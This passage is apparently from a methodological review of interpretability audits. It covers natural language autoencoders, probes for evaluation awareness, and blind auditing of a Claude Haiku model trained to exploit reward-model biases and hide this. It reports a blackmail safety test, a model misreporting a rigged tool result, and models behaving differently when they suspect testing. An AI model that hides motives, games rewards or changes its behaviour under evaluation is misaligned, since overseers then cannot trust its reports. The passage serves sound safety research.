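Finding the predicted examples in the training data is much stronger evidence than a plausible description. NLA descriptions often contain false claims that fit the text, so a description of a Russian-speaking user could easily be wrong. But the NLA did not produce the training data, and the prediction was specific, so a search for English prompts with untranslated replies would have been less likely to succeed if the descriptions had been invented. Nobody had asked the tool about Russian, so the wording of a question could not have suggested the answer.

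The discovery is stronger evidence for the explanation of the behaviour than for the NLA. A Russian reply to an English prompt suggests a problem with multilingual data, so the investigators might have found the fault without the tool. The verbalizer also began as a copy of an early version of Opus 4.6, so it may have learned the same habit from the same data and inferred "Russian" on its own. However, a sparse autoencoder direction associated with Russia also became active at "next". This is some evidence against that possibility, because a sparse autoencoder has much less capacity to make such an inference.

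Another case from the same audit shows the risk of accepting a plausible reading without testing it further. Researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. Sparse autoencoder directions related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected a deliberate lie. An attribution graph, which traces how internal features influence one another, then showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and was drawing on that earlier answer. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception, but only from the point where the model misreported the result. The model may have registered the discrepancy without having planned to misreport the result.

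### Measuring unspoken suspicion

Searching the training data cannot settle whether a model believes it is being tested. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

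To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model grade whether the NLA's descriptions showed awareness of an evaluation. They flagged a transcript if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

That agreement shows that the grader interprets descriptions much as the researchers do, but not that the descriptions are true. It is also too imprecise to validate a rule that flags a transcript if even one of its 50 descriptions is positive. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently, it would flag about 39% of transcripts (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>). Rates on real traffic are therefore a more useful check.

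The researchers made three changes that should affect how strongly the model suspects a test.

The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned being tested. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% on ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 real transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as an approximate noise level, but with so few transcripts the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%.

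To steer the model, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting its activations on a neutral prompt from its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested. Adding this direction at every layer raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with options A to D became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

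Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness. Their NLAs indicated this awareness more often on evaluations than on real traffic, and less often after the prompts were rewritten to look less like tests. But an NLA that only described test-like text would also produce both results, so the results do little to distinguish detecting awareness from describing the text.

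There are signs that the NLA describes the text. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, but both could describe a style. Claude was told to consider "domain/genre signals", among other features, when writing the NLA's first training descriptions. The two flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the text was about tests even though the model was not taking one.

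Steering is harder to explain this way because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But the researchers add a direction for "undergoing testing" to the same activations that the NLA describes. An NLA that detected this direction would mention tests even if the direction represented only the topic of testing, and not a belief that the model was being tested. The experiment is good evidence that the measure responds to the model's internal state, but weak evidence about what that state represents.

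The best evidence against the simpler explanation comes from real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards. The measure stayed low on these conversations, even though they can look like safety tests. But they look less like benchmark questions, so they don't explain the result on SWE-bench. Real programming requests rewritten in the SWE-bench format would be a closer comparison.

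The NLA measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned being tested more often than the measure detected awareness, and even descriptions of tokens next to such remarks showed none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

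### Probes for evaluation awareness

Devbunova ran the kind of comparison that the NLA study lacks, using probes on Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rewrote real chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. A probe trained in the standard way, on benchmark questions and chat messages, classified 94.5% of these rewritten messages as evaluations. It classified almost none that way when the rewriting only made the tone academic, so it was apparently detecting the rigid format.

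Devbunova then trained a probe on data that included both formats in both classes. Its error rate on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%, and it correctly classified every evaluation prompt written as casual conversation. But those casual prompts all came from one dataset, which the probe may have learned to recognise. A model might also reasonably classify a chat message with four lettered options as a test, in which case many of the first probe's "errors" correctly reflected the model's classification.

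Heidari and colleagues tested whether their direction, built from 16 pairs of prompts, could separate prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real user messages in six open models. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model, while random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer.

Random directions, like shuffled labels, cannot rule out exam-like wording as the cue. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the test prompts differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the direction is unlikely to depend on these differences because their 16 pairs match in all three. The argument is reasonable, but a direction built from the word "evaluator" could still respond to text that resembles an evaluation.

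The direction was also a weak predictor of which prompts would make a model mention a test. The strongest correlation was below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than the strongest correlation for random directions.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied a stricter control to directions from another study. Noël rebuilt each direction from the original pairs of prompts, but randomly reversed which prompt in each pair counted as positive. The score was the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Across four models and two prompt formats, the scores of these meaningless directions averaged 70–116% of the published scores. Taking the best layer accounts for part of this. The test prompts were also easy to separate by their wording; a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993.

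Noël also wrote 36 pairs of framings, each with one for evaluation and one for ordinary use, and placed them around identical tasks. The choice of framing determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. Across four Qwen models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. Correlations over four models are usually unreliable, but these trends largely held when Noël repeated the analysis on separate halves of the test prompts. A researcher who expected awareness to grow with size could have chosen a framing that confirmed this, perhaps without realising it.

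Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 gives similar reason for caution. The researchers built four directions related to evaluation awareness from different prompts and subtracted each from the model's activations. One made misaligned behaviour moderately more common in automated audits. The other three had much smaller effects, as did control directions built from sentences on unrelated topics such as trains.

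### Looking for a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Other researchers had trained it on invented documents about reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents described a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in these models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of them and to hide this. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that Haiku knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

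Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even those with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the task. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they could search all the training data, they mostly looked in the later stages, and the NLA helped.

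The NLA was never trained directly on the invented documents, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, which was trained on them. Its reference to the Oxford study may therefore have come from that training instead of the activations. An auditor would get a useful lead either way. A researcher could test this by running the same NLA on activations from an unaltered Haiku.

The choice of layer is a greater problem. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a direction for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models. Knowing the answer therefore helped the researchers choose the tool, and an auditor with a new model would not have that knowledge.

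The grading may also have favoured NLAs slightly. An earlier rubric had given too little credit to correct reports based on evidence from inside the model, so the researchers extended it to credit that evidence. They adjusted the rubric until it matched their own judgments of 22 reports, then froze it before grading all the runs.

A tool that succeeds on a planted motive may not work on ordinary behaviour, since narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces. In *Would this change your answer?*, activation-based tools clearly helped when researchers had planted the behaviour. On unplanted behaviours, they gave no benefit beyond reading the transcript, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night optimising their prompts and settings.

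### Blind investigation and advance registration

An investigator who knows that a model has a hidden motive will keep looking until they find one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the published experiment, but it still knew that there was something to find.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) removes that certainty with a "blind auditor", a language model that reads another model's answers and is told only that the model may have a hidden behaviour. But the auditor is also told to commit to the most likely behaviour even if the evidence is weak, which encourages false alarms. The successes of such an auditor can't be interpreted without its results on unaltered models.

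*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) has a more complete design. The researchers planted three kinds of flaw in the prediction models and gave the auditor, a language model, only their predictions. The auditor had to report its findings in a form that a program could check, and the researchers set the rules for judging them before the first run.

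Registration can also protect against errors in the answer key. AuditBench is a collection of models with planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) registered two requirements before using it to test a new auditing method. A model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model. Only 7 of 13 models qualified, and the method worked on all 7. If the researchers had excluded the other six after seeing the method's results, nobody could have told whether they did so because the models were bad tests or because the method had failed on them.

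Registration varies in strictness. For *Computation, not weight access* (2026), another study of medical models, the researchers saved their plan and scoring code before each experiment, but they did so internally and designed later experiments after seeing earlier results. *The Agent Knew* (2026), which uses internal states to forecast unauthorised actions by AI agents, includes a record of when the researchers locked their predictions and how they deviated from them, but its main scoreboard lists only the confirmed predictions, and the failed ones are in a separate repository. Noël wrote two predictions before seeing the relevant data and reports the one that failed alongside the one that held.

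*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results. The platform would help expose selective reporting after publication, whereas registration makes such reporting harder from the start.

Anthropic's audits use some of these safeguards, including control directions and a frozen rubric, but Anthropic doesn't present the Russian case or the evaluation-awareness measurements as blind or registered tests. A blind version of the Russian case would be fairly simple. One group would read the NLA's descriptions and write down the fault it expected in the training data. A second group would search for that fault and for several decoys, without knowing which was which. Training datasets are so large that some decoys might turn up too, and the more often they did, the weaker a match would be as evidence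 for the NLA.
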